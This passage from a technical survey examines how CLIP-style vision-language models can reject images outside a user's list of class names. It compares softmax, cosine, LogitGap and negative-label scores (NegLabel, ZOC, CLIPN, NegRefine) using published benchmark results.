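So far we have assumed that each image has one true class, but many photographs show several things. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images contain objects from more than one ImageNet class. Suppose the list has only "dog" and a photograph shows a cyclist with a dog in the background. A user searching an archive for dogs will want this photograph, but a user collecting portraits of dogs will not. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as unknown only if no listed object appears anywhere in it, so they would not count this one as unknown, which suits the first user.

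CLIP's usual image vector suits the second user better. The encoder computes a vector for each region of the image and combines them in a weighted average, and the weights don't depend on the user's list. A large unlisted object can therefore drown out a small listed one. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score that looks at the regions separately. With the model they used, there are 14 × 14 of them. If $s_{r,i}$ is the cosine similarity between region $r$ and name $i$, the local score is

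$$S_{\text{local}} = \max_{r,\,i} \frac{e^{s_{r,i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{r,j}/\tau}}$$

The program applies the softmax in each region and keeps the highest share it finds anywhere. It then adds this to the global score, which is the highest softmax share for the whole image:

$$S = S_{\text{global}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{local}}$$

A small weight $\lambda$ favours images dominated by a listed object, and a large one also admits images where the listed object is small or appears alongside unlisted things. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the user's needs. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, two collections of busier scenes.

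The MS-COCO test used 5,000 images that each contained one listed class and at least one unlisted class, and all of them counted as known. The average AUROC was 85.6% with the global score, 83.7% with the local score and 87.9% with both. When the thresholds were set so that the combined and global scores accepted about the same number of unknown images, the combined score accepted 3,817 of the known images and the global score 3,247. Traffic lights, which are usually small, accounted for 133 of the extra 570.

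These results support the method for a user who wants every image that contains a listed object. For the portrait collector, many of the extra acceptances would be mistakes. The local score also takes a maximum over 196 regions, so a single patch that happens to resemble a listed name can get an image accepted. That may be why the local score alone had an AUROC of only 59.5% on Textures when the known images came from ImageNet.

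The combined score also did slightly better than the global score on ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 91.5% against 90.8%. But the unknown images in that test came partly from the Places and Textures datasets, and a method's AUROC falls when it correctly finds listed objects in the backgrounds of those images.

### What a user can specify

A user can remove much of the ambiguity in advance by specifying the sense of each name ("crane, a wading bird"), the level of detail, and whether an object in the background counts. The user decides how to treat background objects by choosing the score, but has to describe the sense and level of detail in the text given to the model. The evidence that models follow such text is mixed.

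Adding a few words to a class name to settle its sense often works, as with "common sorrel horse". *Vision Meets Definitions* (2023) added WordNet definitions to CLIP in a task where the model has to pick the right picture for an ambiguous word. The definitions helped even with highly ambiguous words, though there was still room to improve on those words. However, picking the best match is easier than rejecting images that don't belong to the class. Given "crane, a wading bird", a model could score a picture of the bird above one of the machine, but still score the machine high enough to accept it when no bird is present.

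*MYOPIA* (2026) lists several methods that improve CLIP's classification with descriptions or hierarchies written by language models, but notes that vision-language models remain sensitive to how specific a text is. Xu and colleagues found that a short, correct text such as "a picture with a dog" can score lower than a detailed caption that is partly false. If a user defines one class at length and gives only names for the others, the difference in detail may change the scores, whether or not the definition fits the image.

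Visual examples can resolve some of the ambiguity in a class name. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase. Carion and colleagues call the task "intrinsically ambiguous", since "mouse" can mean an animal or a device and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Their test therefore uses annotations from three experts and accepts more than one valid reading. Users can also draw boxes around objects to include or exclude, but the boxes have to agree with the phrase. If someone types "fish" and then boxes only the tail, the model's behaviour is undefined, and Carion and colleagues advise changing the phrase instead.

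## Scoring an image against the listed names alone

Once the user has settled what each name covers, the program still has to determine whether an image belongs under any of them. The method that takes the least computation is to derive a rejection score from the similarities between the image and the listed names, which the program has already calculated to pick its answer. Some scores use only the highest similarity, while others also use how far it exceeds the others.

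### Six scores from one row of similarities

Let $s_1, \dots, s_K$ be the cosine similarities between an image and the $K$ listed names, and let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be the softmax probabilities computed from them at temperature $\tau$. In every row of the table, a higher score means the image looks more like a known input.

| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine | $\max_i s_i$ | a close match with any name |
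| Maximum sigmoid | $\max_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s_i+b)}}$ | a close match with any name |
| Maximum softmax | $\max_i p_i$ with $\tau = 0.01$ | a lead over the nearest competitors |
| MCM | $\max_i p_i$ with $\tau = 1$ | a lead over the average name |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | shares concentrated on a few names |
| Energy | $\tau \ln \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}$ | close matches with one or more names |

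A model such as SigLIP learns the sigmoid's parameters $a$ and $b$ in training. Since $a$ is positive, the sigmoid puts images in the same order as the cosine similarity, so the two scores have the same AUROC.

The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity rises by 0.05, the shares stay the same. A high share therefore means that one name matches the image better than the others do, even if all of them match it poorly.

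Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the detector that Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same formula as the maximum softmax but a much higher temperature. Later papers often use the name for other temperatures too. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread across the names. It is zero when one name has the whole share and $\ln K$ when all $K$ names have equal shares, so the score uses its negative. The energy score comes from work on conventional classifiers and is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, multiplied by the temperature.

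### Deleting one name from a short list

Suppose the list is "wolf, husky, cat", and a photograph of a wolf has similarities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22 with the three names. If the user deletes "wolf", the photograph becomes an unknown input, so a useful score should fall.

| Score | With "wolf" listed | Without "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.947 | 0.881 |
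| Negative entropy at $\tau = 0.01$ | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| MCM | 0.342 | 0.505 |

The first three scores fall, but the softmax still gives "husky" a share of 88%, which many people would read as near certainty. MCM rises even though the only correct name is no longer on the list. This is because the shares are almost equal at temperature 1, so the top share is just above one third with three names and just above one half with two.

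For similarities as close together as CLIP's, a good approximation is

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\, e^{\,s_{\max} - \bar{s}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over the list. The exponential measures how far the best name leads the average, and the factor $1/K$ depends only on the length of the list. With a lead of 0.10, an image scores about 0.0011 on a list of 1,000 names and 0.11 on a list of ten. A threshold of 0.0011 might be sensible for the long list, but it would accept every image on the short one, where no score can be below 0.1.

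So a threshold set for one vocabulary doesn't carry over to another. The same is true at CLIP's usual temperature. Adding the synonym "grey wolf", which also has a similarity of 0.27, to the original list lowers the top share from 94.7% to 48.6%.

An image's highest cosine similarity to any listed name depends on the whole list, although its similarity to each name doesn't depend on the others. Each extra name gives an unknown image another chance of a good match, so a cosine threshold that works for ten names may accept too many unknown images with a thousand.

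With a single name on the list, the softmax gives that name a share of 1 for every image, whether it shows a wolf or a teapot, and the entropy is always zero. A user who wants to find only wolves therefore has to use the cosine, sigmoid or energy score, or add other names for comparison.

### The case for temperature 1

None of this affects comparisons between images scored with the same list, which is how researchers usually test MCM. Ming and colleagues argue that, with a fixed list, the softmax separates known from unknown images better than the cosine similarity does. They observed that an unknown image tends to be about equally similar to all the listed names, whereas a known image has one similarity that stands out from the average. The highest similarities of the two groups overlap considerably, especially with long lists, so the lead over the other names provides information that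 the highest similarity alone does not.

They attribute this to how CLIP learns. A conventional classifier learns to push the right class's output far above the rest, and a softmax can exaggerate differences that are already too large. For such classifiers, the energy score often works better than the softmax. CLIP's similarities are much closer together, and the softmax magnifies the small differences between them. The order was reversed in a comparison by Hu and colleagues with the 1,000 ImageNet names, where MCM had an average AUROC of 90.8% and the energy score 79.6%.

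Ming and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee. They assume that, for every unknown image, the second-highest similarity $s_{(2)}$ exceeds the average of all the similarities except the highest by less than some amount $\delta$. Let $\theta$ be the threshold for the softmax score and $\theta_{\cos}$ the one for the cosine score. The softmax then accepts no more unknown images than the cosine does, provided that

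$$\tau > \frac{\theta\,(K-1)\,(\theta_{\cos} + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\theta - 1}$$

The required temperature rises with $\delta$. If the list contains several relatives of the unlisted class, such as a dozen dog breeds when the photograph shows a wolf, the second-highest similarity may be well above most of the others, and the guarantee then applies only at a higher temperature. The guarantee is also only that the softmax will do no worse.

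In their experiments, they kept the temperature at 1 for every list. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead makes it depend on the dataset, and *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* says that it needs tuning. Someone who has only names can't tune it, because tuning requires images. The maximum cosine score has no temperature, and the fine-tuning paper found that this score works well after further training on the listed classes, especially when those classes resemble one another.

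Ming and colleagues tested MCM with several lists against the same four collections of supposedly unknown images: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Listed names | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| 101 foods | 1.9% | 99.4% |
| 200 bird species | 7.1% | 98.7% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 32.6% | 94.5% |

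Rejection became harder as the ImageNet lists grew, but length alone doesn't explain the results, since the 200 bird species gave a much lower FPR95 than the 100 ImageNet classes. Birds and foods have little in common with most photographs of scenes and textures. A broad list of everyday things is more likely to include something that resembles an unknown image. It is also more likely to include something the image actually shows, and accepting such an image is correct but counts as an error.

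### Deleting the right name from a list of 1,000

Miller and colleagues applied their deletion test to all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They first classified each image with all 1,000 names on the list and kept the correct answers. They then removed the name of the image's own class and ran the test again, so every answer counted as an error. A good rejection score should be high for the correct answers and low for the errors.

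CLIP gave 31,023 correct answers in the first run. Accepting every answer from both pools would give a precision of 31,023 out of 81,023, or 38.3%. For each model, the table compares precision without rejection to precision with a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers. The score is the maximum softmax, or the maximum sigmoid for SigLIP.

| Model | Accuracy with all names | AUROC | Precision if everything is accepted | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
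|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 79.7% | 38.3% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 39.5% | 48.1% | 8.3% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 79.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 3.4% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 81.0% | 43.1% | 52.1% | 2.2% or 5.2% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9% | 44.0% | 54.7% | 10.5% |

(Miller and colleagues give two different values for SigLIP's recall.)

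With CLIP, rejection raised precision by only about eight percentage points. The figures imply that a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers also accepts roughly 34,000 of the 50,000 errors, or 69%. A threshold high enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct would keep only about 1,050 of CLIP's 31,023 correct answers, because some errors have very high softmax shares, like "husky" in the example, and the threshold has to be above nearly all of them.

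The choice of score made a modest difference. CLIP's AUROC was 72.2% with the maximum cosine, 79.7% with the softmax and 80.2% with entropy. The cosine score did worse than the softmax for all five models where the two could be compared, and for ALIGN no cosine threshold reached 95% precision. The best combination was LanguageBind with entropy, which reached 58.4% precision at 95% recall and 11.1% recall at 95% precision.

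The test is hard because the classes most similar to the missing one all stay on the list. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so when the right breed is missing, a program can still choose from dozens of similar ones. A user with the list "dog, bus, chair" would rarely face this problem, but someone identifying birds or car models might face it often.

Some answers counted as errors are correct, because the list may still contain a synonym, such as "notebook" for "laptop", or the name of a second object in the photograph. This makes performance look worse than it is.

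CLIP got 18,977 images wrong in the first run. Deleting the correct name for one of these images leaves the same wrong answer in first place, with a slightly higher softmax share because the total is split among one fewer name. These images make up 38% of the errors in the second run, so the test partly measures whether a score can detect ordinary confusion between listed classes.

Miller and colleagues also measured how well the softmax detects that confusion, using only the wrong answers from the first run. For CLIP, recall at 95% precision was 30.0%, against 3.4% in the deletion test. They conclude that missing names are harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. However, part of the difference arises because the deletion test has 50,000 errors instead of 18,977. AUROC, which does not depend on the number of errors, was only slightly lower in the deletion test, at 79.7% against 80.7%.

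SigLIP showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 70.2% for ordinary mistakes and 81.0% for missing names. This fits the way its sigmoid score works. When a photograph shows a wolf and the list has both "wolf" and "husky", both names can score high, so a high score doesn't show that the model chose the right one.

These results are from 2024, and newer encoders may do better. Miller and colleagues chose the six models to demonstrate a general weakness, not to find the best performer. The more accurate models generally separated the two pools better, but even the most accurate one had many errors above the threshold.

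### LogitGap and the runner-up names

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tries to get more out of the same similarities with a score called LogitGap. A logit is a classifier's output before the softmax, which for CLIP is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. The program sorts the logits from highest to lowest, $z'_1 \geq z'_2 \geq \dots$, and averages the lead of the first over the next ones:

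$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(z'_1 - z'_j\right)$$

In the wolf example, the cosine similarity for "wolf" is 0.03 and 0.05 higher than for the other two names, so the score with all three names is 0.04. Without "wolf" in the list, the score is 0.02.

$N$ is the number of names the program keeps. The paper found that the lowest-ranked names add mostly noise, because their similarities look much the same for known and unknown images. If $N$ is too small, the program loses useful information about the runners-up. The default is 20% of the list, and results with 100 ImageNet classes were fairly stable between 20% and 50%. On a list of fewer than ten names, 20% is less than two names, so the user has to choose $N$ some other way, and with only one name the score is undefined.

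A second version chooses $N$ using up to 100 images of listed classes. It makes artificial unknown images by blending the vectors of the known ones and adding noise. It then picks the $N$ that gives the artificial images the highest average runner-up logits relative to those of the known images.

The table gives FPR95 for the default version. The first two rows are averages over three collections of unknown images: NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. The last two rows use classes that resemble the listed ones.

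| Listed names | Unknown images | Maximum cosine | MCM | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | three collections | 77.5% | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | three collections | 46.7% | 49.9% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 20.2% | 22.6% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 8.4% | 6.4% | 3.8% |

LogitGap had the lowest rate in every row. Its advantage was clearest on the short lists, but with 1,000 names it still accepted three quarters of the unknown images. On NINCO alone, where people had checked every image, its FPR95 was 76.8%, compared with 79.7% for MCM. GL-MCM, which also scores image regions separately, averaged 75.3% over the three collections, almost the same as LogitGap.

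The cosine score had a lower FPR95 than MCM in three of the four rows, and their AUROCs differed by less than half a percentage point in all four. Miller and colleagues, however, had found the softmax clearly better than the cosine. Which score works better therefore seems to depend on the list and the unknown images.

LogitGap and the softmax score differ in how they weight the top logit's leads over the other names. At CLIP's usual temperature, the softmax score depends almost entirely on the closest competitors, whereas LogitGap weights all the names it keeps equally. The paper instead attributes LogitGap's advantage to the softmax discarding the absolute size of the logits, but LogitGap discards it too, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the leads unchanged.

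At temperature 1, the difference is even smaller. As the approximation above shows, MCM then depends on how far the top name's score exceeds the average score, and so does LogitGap if it keeps the whole list. The two would then rank images almost identically, so any advantage LogitGap has over MCM at this temperature must come mostly from dropping the lowest-ranked names.

The paper also proves that LogitGap accepts no more unknown images than MCM when MCM's temperature is above $2(K-1)$. With 1,000 names, the threshold is 1,998, far higher than anyone uses, so the support for LogitGap comes from the experiments.

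### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

All the scores so far assume that images of a class should be close to the text vector of its name. Hu and colleagues argue that the text vector is the wrong reference point. Earlier studies had found that CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of its vector space, which is known as the modality gap. Even a perfectly chosen name therefore has a vector some distance from the images it describes.

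To find a better point, Hu and colleagues first suppose that labelled images are available. They look for the vector $w_y$ for each class $y$ that would classify these images best. Apart from scaling to length 1, their solution is

$$w_y \propto \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} (1-\pi_{iy})\, z_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i \neq y} \pi_{iy}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ is its class and $\pi_{iy}$ is the softmax share that class $y$ gets for it. Images of the class pull the vector towards them, especially those with a low share. Images of other classes push it away if they resemble the class. The best vector is therefore a combination of image vectors, and no text is involved.

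They then prove a lower bound on the distance between a name's text vector $r_y$ and this best vector:

$$\|r_y - w_y\|^2 \geq 2\left(1 - \|\text{Proj}(r_y)\|\right)$$

Here $\text{Proj}(r_y)$ is the part of the text vector that some combination of the image vectors can reproduce. Rewording the text can't fully close the gap if the new text vector still has a part that the image vectors can't reproduce.

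The bound could be zero. The CLIP model in the main tests uses vectors of 512 numbers, so 512 images with sufficiently varied vectors could reproduce any text vector exactly. Text vectors might still be far from the best image-based ones, but this would have to be measured, because the theorem would not imply it.

Their method updates the class vectors while the system is in use, starting from the text vectors of the listed names. It processes the test images one at a time. If an image's top softmax share reaches 95%, the method treats the image as known and uses CLIP's own shares as approximate labels. It then shifts the class vectors slightly to fit the image better. The rejection score is the top softmax share computed with the updated vectors. The method needs no labeled images, but it does need a stream of test images, and an image's score depends on which images came before it.

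With only the 1,000 ImageNet names, the method reduced average FPR95 from MCM's 43.9% to 30.5% and raised AUROC from 90.8% to 92.1%. With 10,000 extra names, the same CLIP model reached an FPR95 of 12.8% and an AUROC of 97.8%. The separate results for the four collections are more informative than the averages because the collections differ in how many of their images show an ImageNet class.

| Unknown images | MCM's FPR95 | FPR95 with updated vectors | MCM's AUROC | AUROC with updated vectors |
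|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.2% | 7.5% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| SUN | 38.8% | 27.8% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Places | 46.2% | 44.2% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| Textures | 58.5% | 42.5% | 86.1% | 90.3% |

FPR95 fell most on iNaturalist, the cleanest of the four datasets. But iNaturalist contains plants that look quite unlike most ImageNet classes, so this improvement doesn't show that the method can reject unlisted classes that resemble listed ones. AUROC fell on Places, but this is weak evidence either way because more than half of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked showed a listed class.

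Close relatives of the listed classes could cause errors in the method's updates. In the earlier example with the list "dog, cat, horse", the photograph of a wolf got a share of 99.7% for "dog". The method would accept that photograph as a confident example and move the vector for "dog" towards wolves. After many such photographs, wolves might become harder to reject.

### Where the threshold comes from

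Most papers set the threshold using the known images in the test itself, so that 95% of them pass. This is fine for comparing methods, but a zero-shot user has only a list of names and no known images for setting a threshold.

*LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) points out that the usual measures don't test whether the user can set a threshold for accepting images. AUROC requires no threshold, and FPR95 assumes that known images are available to set one. A method can therefore do well on both without giving the user any way to decide whether to accept a particular photograph. The problem is worst when the user names only one class, which is the task in the paper's title, because the softmax share is then 1 for every image.

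Images are a better basis than intuition for choosing a threshold. An intuitive threshold, such as a softmax share of 50%, would accept the wolf labelled "husky" and could reject a wolf when both "wolf" and "grey wolf" are on the list. With MCM and 1,000 names, the useful thresholds are only slightly above 0.001.

The simplest remedy is to collect some images of the listed classes. With 100 of them, the user can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the images are a random sample of the known images the system will receive, a threshold set this way will accept between 91% and 98% of new known images about nine times out of ten. But it doesn't limit how many unknown images get through. In the deletion test, a threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers let through about 69% of the errors.

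A user can also set the threshold with images that belong to no listed class, which are often easier to find. Luo and colleagues did something like this when they chose a similarity threshold that only about 5% of 2,000 ordinary images exceeded. This limits how many images of that kind are accepted, but the threshold may be too low to reject images from classes closely related to the listed ones, or so high that it rejects many images that do belong to listed classes.

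With either approach, the user has to set the threshold again whenever the list changes. Image vectors don't depend on the list, so the program can store them and compute new scores as soon as it has the text vectors for the new names. The user still has to check which stored images the new list covers, since adding "wolf" makes every stored image of a wolf a known one.

Researchers have also trained classifiers to learn their own thresholds, but according to *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* this again requires images of the known classes. The paper names only two zero-shot methods that need no such images. Esmaeilpour and colleagues' method generates extra words for each image, and CLIPN trains CLIP further so that it can also represent the absence of a class. Both methods compare the image with alternatives as well as the listed names, so the program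 can reject the image when an alternative matches better. But the experiments on both methods mostly reported measures such as AUROC, which don't measure how often the resulting decisions are right.

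## Adding names that stand for everything else

With negative names, the program can reject an image even if it matches a listed name fairly well. For example, if the list is "husky, cat" and "wolf" is a negative name, a photograph of a wolf can match "wolf" better than "husky".

Choosing these names is difficult because the unlisted classes include almost everything. Researchers have generated names from the image, picked them from a dictionary, asked a language model for them, learned them from training images, and used random strings of letters.

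### A score that compares listed and negative names

The simplest rule is to reject an image whenever its best match is a negative name. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced a method named NegLabel, which compares all the listed names with all the negative ones. If an image has similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$ with the listed names and $n_1, \dots, n_M$ with the negative names, its score is

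$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

This is the part of the softmax that goes to the listed names. With no negative names, it is 1 for every image.

The earlier photograph of a wolf has invented similarities of 0.24 with "husky", 0.22 with "cat" and 0.27 with "wolf", which is now a negative name. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the program multiplies the similarities by 100 and takes exponentials. Scaled so that "wolf" has a weight of 1, "husky" has a weight of 0.050 and "cat" 0.007. The score is the listed names' share of the total weight, 0.057 divided by 1.057, or about 0.05, so any reasonable threshold rejects the image. Without the negative name, "husky" had a share of 88%.

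Negative names that match poorly can also lower the score if there are enough of them. Suppose "wolf" is not among the negative names, and the program instead has 10,000 irrelevant ones, each with a similarity of 0.15. Together they outweigh "husky" and "cat", and the score falls to 0.48. A grouped version of NegLabel reduces this effect by dividing the negative names into groups, computing the score separately with each group and averaging the results. With 100 groups of 100 names, the average in this example is 0.99.

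Grouping also weakens the effect of a correct negative name. If one of the 100 groups contains "wolf", that group's score drops to 0.05, but the average is still 0.98. NegRefine (Ansari et al.) needed a threshold of 0.91 to accept 95% of ImageNet images with a score of this type. At that threshold, the program would reject the photograph only if about nine of the 100 groups contained a name that matches as well as "wolf". A large dictionary may contain that many, such as "timber wolf" and "coyote", but a short list of negative names probably would not.

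### Names generated from the image

The most direct approach is to give CLIP the names of the unknown classes as well as the known ones, as Fort and colleagues did in 2021. Esmaeilpour and colleagues objected that nobody has these names in practice. Their method, ZOC, produces new candidate names for every image.

ZOC adds a text decoder to CLIP's image encoder. The decoder is a version of the language model BERT, trained to write captions for photographs from MS-COCO. For a new image, it predicts a caption one word at a time, and ZOC keeps the $k$ most probable words at each position because a single best caption would give too few alternatives. ZOC then puts these words and the listed names into the usual template and computes a softmax over all of them. The larger the generated words' total share of the softmax, the more likely the image is to be unknown. This share equals one minus the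 NegLabel score, with the generated words as the negative names.

In the boat example, ZOC rejected the image even though the decoder didn't produce the word "boat", because other generated words matched the image better than "airplane" or "bird" did. A negative name therefore only has to match the image better than the listed names do, even if it isn't the right name for the image.

The method works less well with long lists. Miyai and colleagues warn in their survey that the decoder may not produce useful candidates when the list has many classes. When Ansari and colleagues compared methods using the 1,000 ImageNet names, ZOC accepted 80% of the unknown images at 95% recall, while MCM, which uses no negative names, accepted 53%. One likely reason is that captions use everyday words. If the list has "dalmatian" and the decoder generates "dog" for a picture of one, that word counts against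 the image even though its class is on the list.

### Names from a dictionary or a language model

NegLabel chooses its negative names before it processes any images. It starts with the nouns and adjectives in WordNet and measures how far each word's text vector is from the vectors of the listed names. Ansari and colleagues report that it keeps the 15% of words least similar to the list. NegLabel uses the same words for every image, so it has to encode them only once.

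To apply the distance rule, the program sorts each candidate word's distances to all the listed names from nearest to farthest and records the distance at a chosen percentile. It keeps the words with the largest recorded distances. If the percentile is above zero, this doesn't guarantee a substantial margin between a negative name and every listed name, although *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* states that it does. At the fifth percentile of 1,000 listed names, for example, about 50 names can be closer to the word than the recorded distance. A word for a type of daisy can therefore qualify, even with "daisy" on the list, because it is far from nearly all the other names.

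With a short list, the rule has the opposite problem. If the list is "husky, cat", the word "wolf" is close to one of the two names, so NegLabel would probably exclude it. The words that best separate a listed class from its relatives are close to the listed names, but words that describe listed images are also close to them.

EOE, another zero-shot method, sends a large language model a written request for plausible names of unlisted classes. Miyai and colleagues explain that changing the request adapts EOE to different tasks, including unknown classes that resemble the listed ones and those that don't. For a list that contains "husky", a language model can suggest "wolf", a name that a search for distant words would miss. However, to choose the request, the user has to decide which kind of unknown image to expect.

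### Teaching the text encoder to say no

Instead of thinking of other names, Fort and colleagues made negative names by adding "the opposite of" to each listed name. This gave a lower AUROC than the listed names alone, 61% instead of 69% with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and 72% instead of 89% with CIFAR-10. The reason is probably that CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe what is in a picture. A phrase such as "the opposite of a cat" still contains the word "cat", so its vector may stay close to pictures of cats.

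*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) tries to fix this through training. CLIPN adds a second text encoder for phrases that express absence, and it learns a "no" prompt instead of using ordinary English wording. The two encoders turn each name on the user's list into vectors for the presence and absence of that class, so the program can compare a photograph with both "cat" and the absence of a cat.

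Miyai and colleagues report that CLIPN needs resource-intensive training on CC-3M, a large collection of captioned images, but can then work with many different lists of names. It counts as zero-shot because the training uses no images from the user's task.

### Learning negative prompts from a few images

If the user has some labelled images of the listed classes, usually one to 16 per class, a program can learn the negative text entries. Part of each entry is a set of artificial words whose vectors the program adjusts during training. Miyai and colleagues describe two such methods, LSN and NegPrompt. Both start from the finding that writing "not a photo of a dog" doesn't work well.

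LSN learns separate negative prompts for each listed class. NegPrompt learns several templates that all the classes share, so a user can apply them to a new name without collecting images for it. IDPrompt trains its prompts on parts of the training images that resemble the listed classes without belonging to them. These parts serve as examples of difficult unknown inputs, although they come from images of known classes.

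Some "negative prompts" describe a known class, so they are not negative names. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, use prompts such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur", where "wolf" and "tiger" are both known classes. An image that matches this prompt should not be rejected on that basis, because the prompt describes a wolf. They use such prompts to make the boundaries between known classes clearer, and pass the information in the learned prompts to a detector that works on image features. They adjust the prompts with labelled images because, as they acknowledge, CLIP's text encoder may fail to convey the word "no".

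### Random strings as negative names

Miller and colleagues tested whether negative names need any meaning. They generated random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and added them to the 1,000 ImageNet names. They then repeated their deletion test. The program rejected an image if its best match was a random string.

The table compares results without negative names to results with 2,500 random strings as negative names. Without negative names, each model makes 50,000 errors when the right name is missing from the list.

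| Model | Errors with random strings | Accuracy before and after | Precision at 95% recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35,092 | 62.1%, 57.3% | 46.2%, 49.8% |
| ALIGN | 37,738 | 65.2%, 61.2% | 48.1%, 49.5% |
| CoCa | 34,360 | 63.4%, 58.2% | 46.0%, 50.9% |
| ImageBind | 22,872 | 76.8%, 68.4% | 52.8%, 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 26,110 | 75.7%, 69.0% | 52.1%, 60.2% |
| LanguageBind | 21,230 | 78.5%, 69.1% | 54.7%, 68.2% |

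For ImageBind, the strings removed 54% of the errors and 11% of the correct answers. The strings probably work as a threshold that varies with the image. A listed name has to score higher than all 2,500 meaningless strings, and a wrong name does so less often than the right one.

The gain in precision is smaller than it looks in the last column. ImageBind kept only 89% of its original correct answers, so "95% recall" in the second figure must mean 95% of the answers it kept, or about 85% of the original ones. A fair comparison would set the threshold without random strings so that it also rejects 15% of the correct answers.

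The strings also helped less when the errors they removed were already easy to detect. When Miller and colleagues added 500 random strings, the errors that disappeared for CLIP and ALIGN were mostly ones with a low softmax share, which a threshold could have rejected anyway. For ImageBind, some of the errors that disappeared had a high share. With 2,500 strings, CLIP's recall at 95% precision fell from 3.4% to 1.6%, while ImageBind's rose from 5.0% to 8.3%.

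Miller and colleagues also skipped the text encoder and drew random vectors with the same average and spread as the vectors of the listed names. With 2,500 of these, SigLIP's errors fell to 2,258, but its accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 21.1%. The same number of random vectors removed only 134 of CoCa's 50,000 errors. The right number therefore depends heavily on the model.

Individual entries also differed in how useful they were. The string "awy" was unusually good at catching ImageBind's errors, while some random vectors caught more known images than unknown ones. Someone could keep only the useful entries, but finding them requires labeled test images.

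### When a negative name matches a listed class

Meaningful negative names can cause known images to be rejected, because they can also describe those images. Suppose "laptop" is listed and "notebook computer" is a negative name. If both match a photograph of a laptop equally well, the score is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.91 rejects the photograph. A negative name that is a subtype of a listed class can lower the score further, since CLIP often matches specific names better than broad ones.

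Ansari and colleagues found such mistakes in CSP, an extension of NegLabel. CSP combines WordNet adjectives with general nouns to make more negative names, such as "pinnate-leaved item". The table shows four ImageNet images that CSP wrongly rejected, with similarities multiplied by 100.

| Listed class | Similarity | Best negative name | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| daisy | 31.9 | blue-eyed african daisy | 34.8 |
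| beach | 27.5 | costa rica | 31.5 |
| bee | 30.2 | tickseed sunflower | 31.9 |
| necklace | 28.9 | pinnate-leaved item | 29.1 |

With only the two names in the first row, the daisy has a NegLabel score of about 0.05, the same as the wolf in the earlier example, even though the daisy is known and the wolf is unknown. The score counts every negative name as evidence against the listed classes, so it depends on the names being chosen correctly.

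The other rows have different causes. The beach photograph wasn't taken in Costa Rica, but CLIP's training data probably included many pictures of beaches with captions that mention the country. The photograph of the bee also shows a flower, and the necklace is shaped like a leaf, so in both cases the negative name fairly describes something in the image.

### How NegRefine corrects the names and the score

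NegRefine starts with CSP's negative names, about 8,500 in total, and deletes any that a language model judges to be a proper noun or a subcategory of one of the ten listed names most similar to it. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories.

Ansari and colleagues argue that deleting proper nouns does little harm, because a general name such as "island" can still catch an unknown image that "tobago" would have caught. They used a language model because WordNet puts "african daisy" and "daisy" on the same level, so its hierarchy doesn't show that an African daisy is a type of daisy. But the second question doesn't cover synonyms or broader terms. If "daisy" is listed, "flower" can stay among the negative names because it isn't a subcategory of "daisy", even though it describes every daisy.

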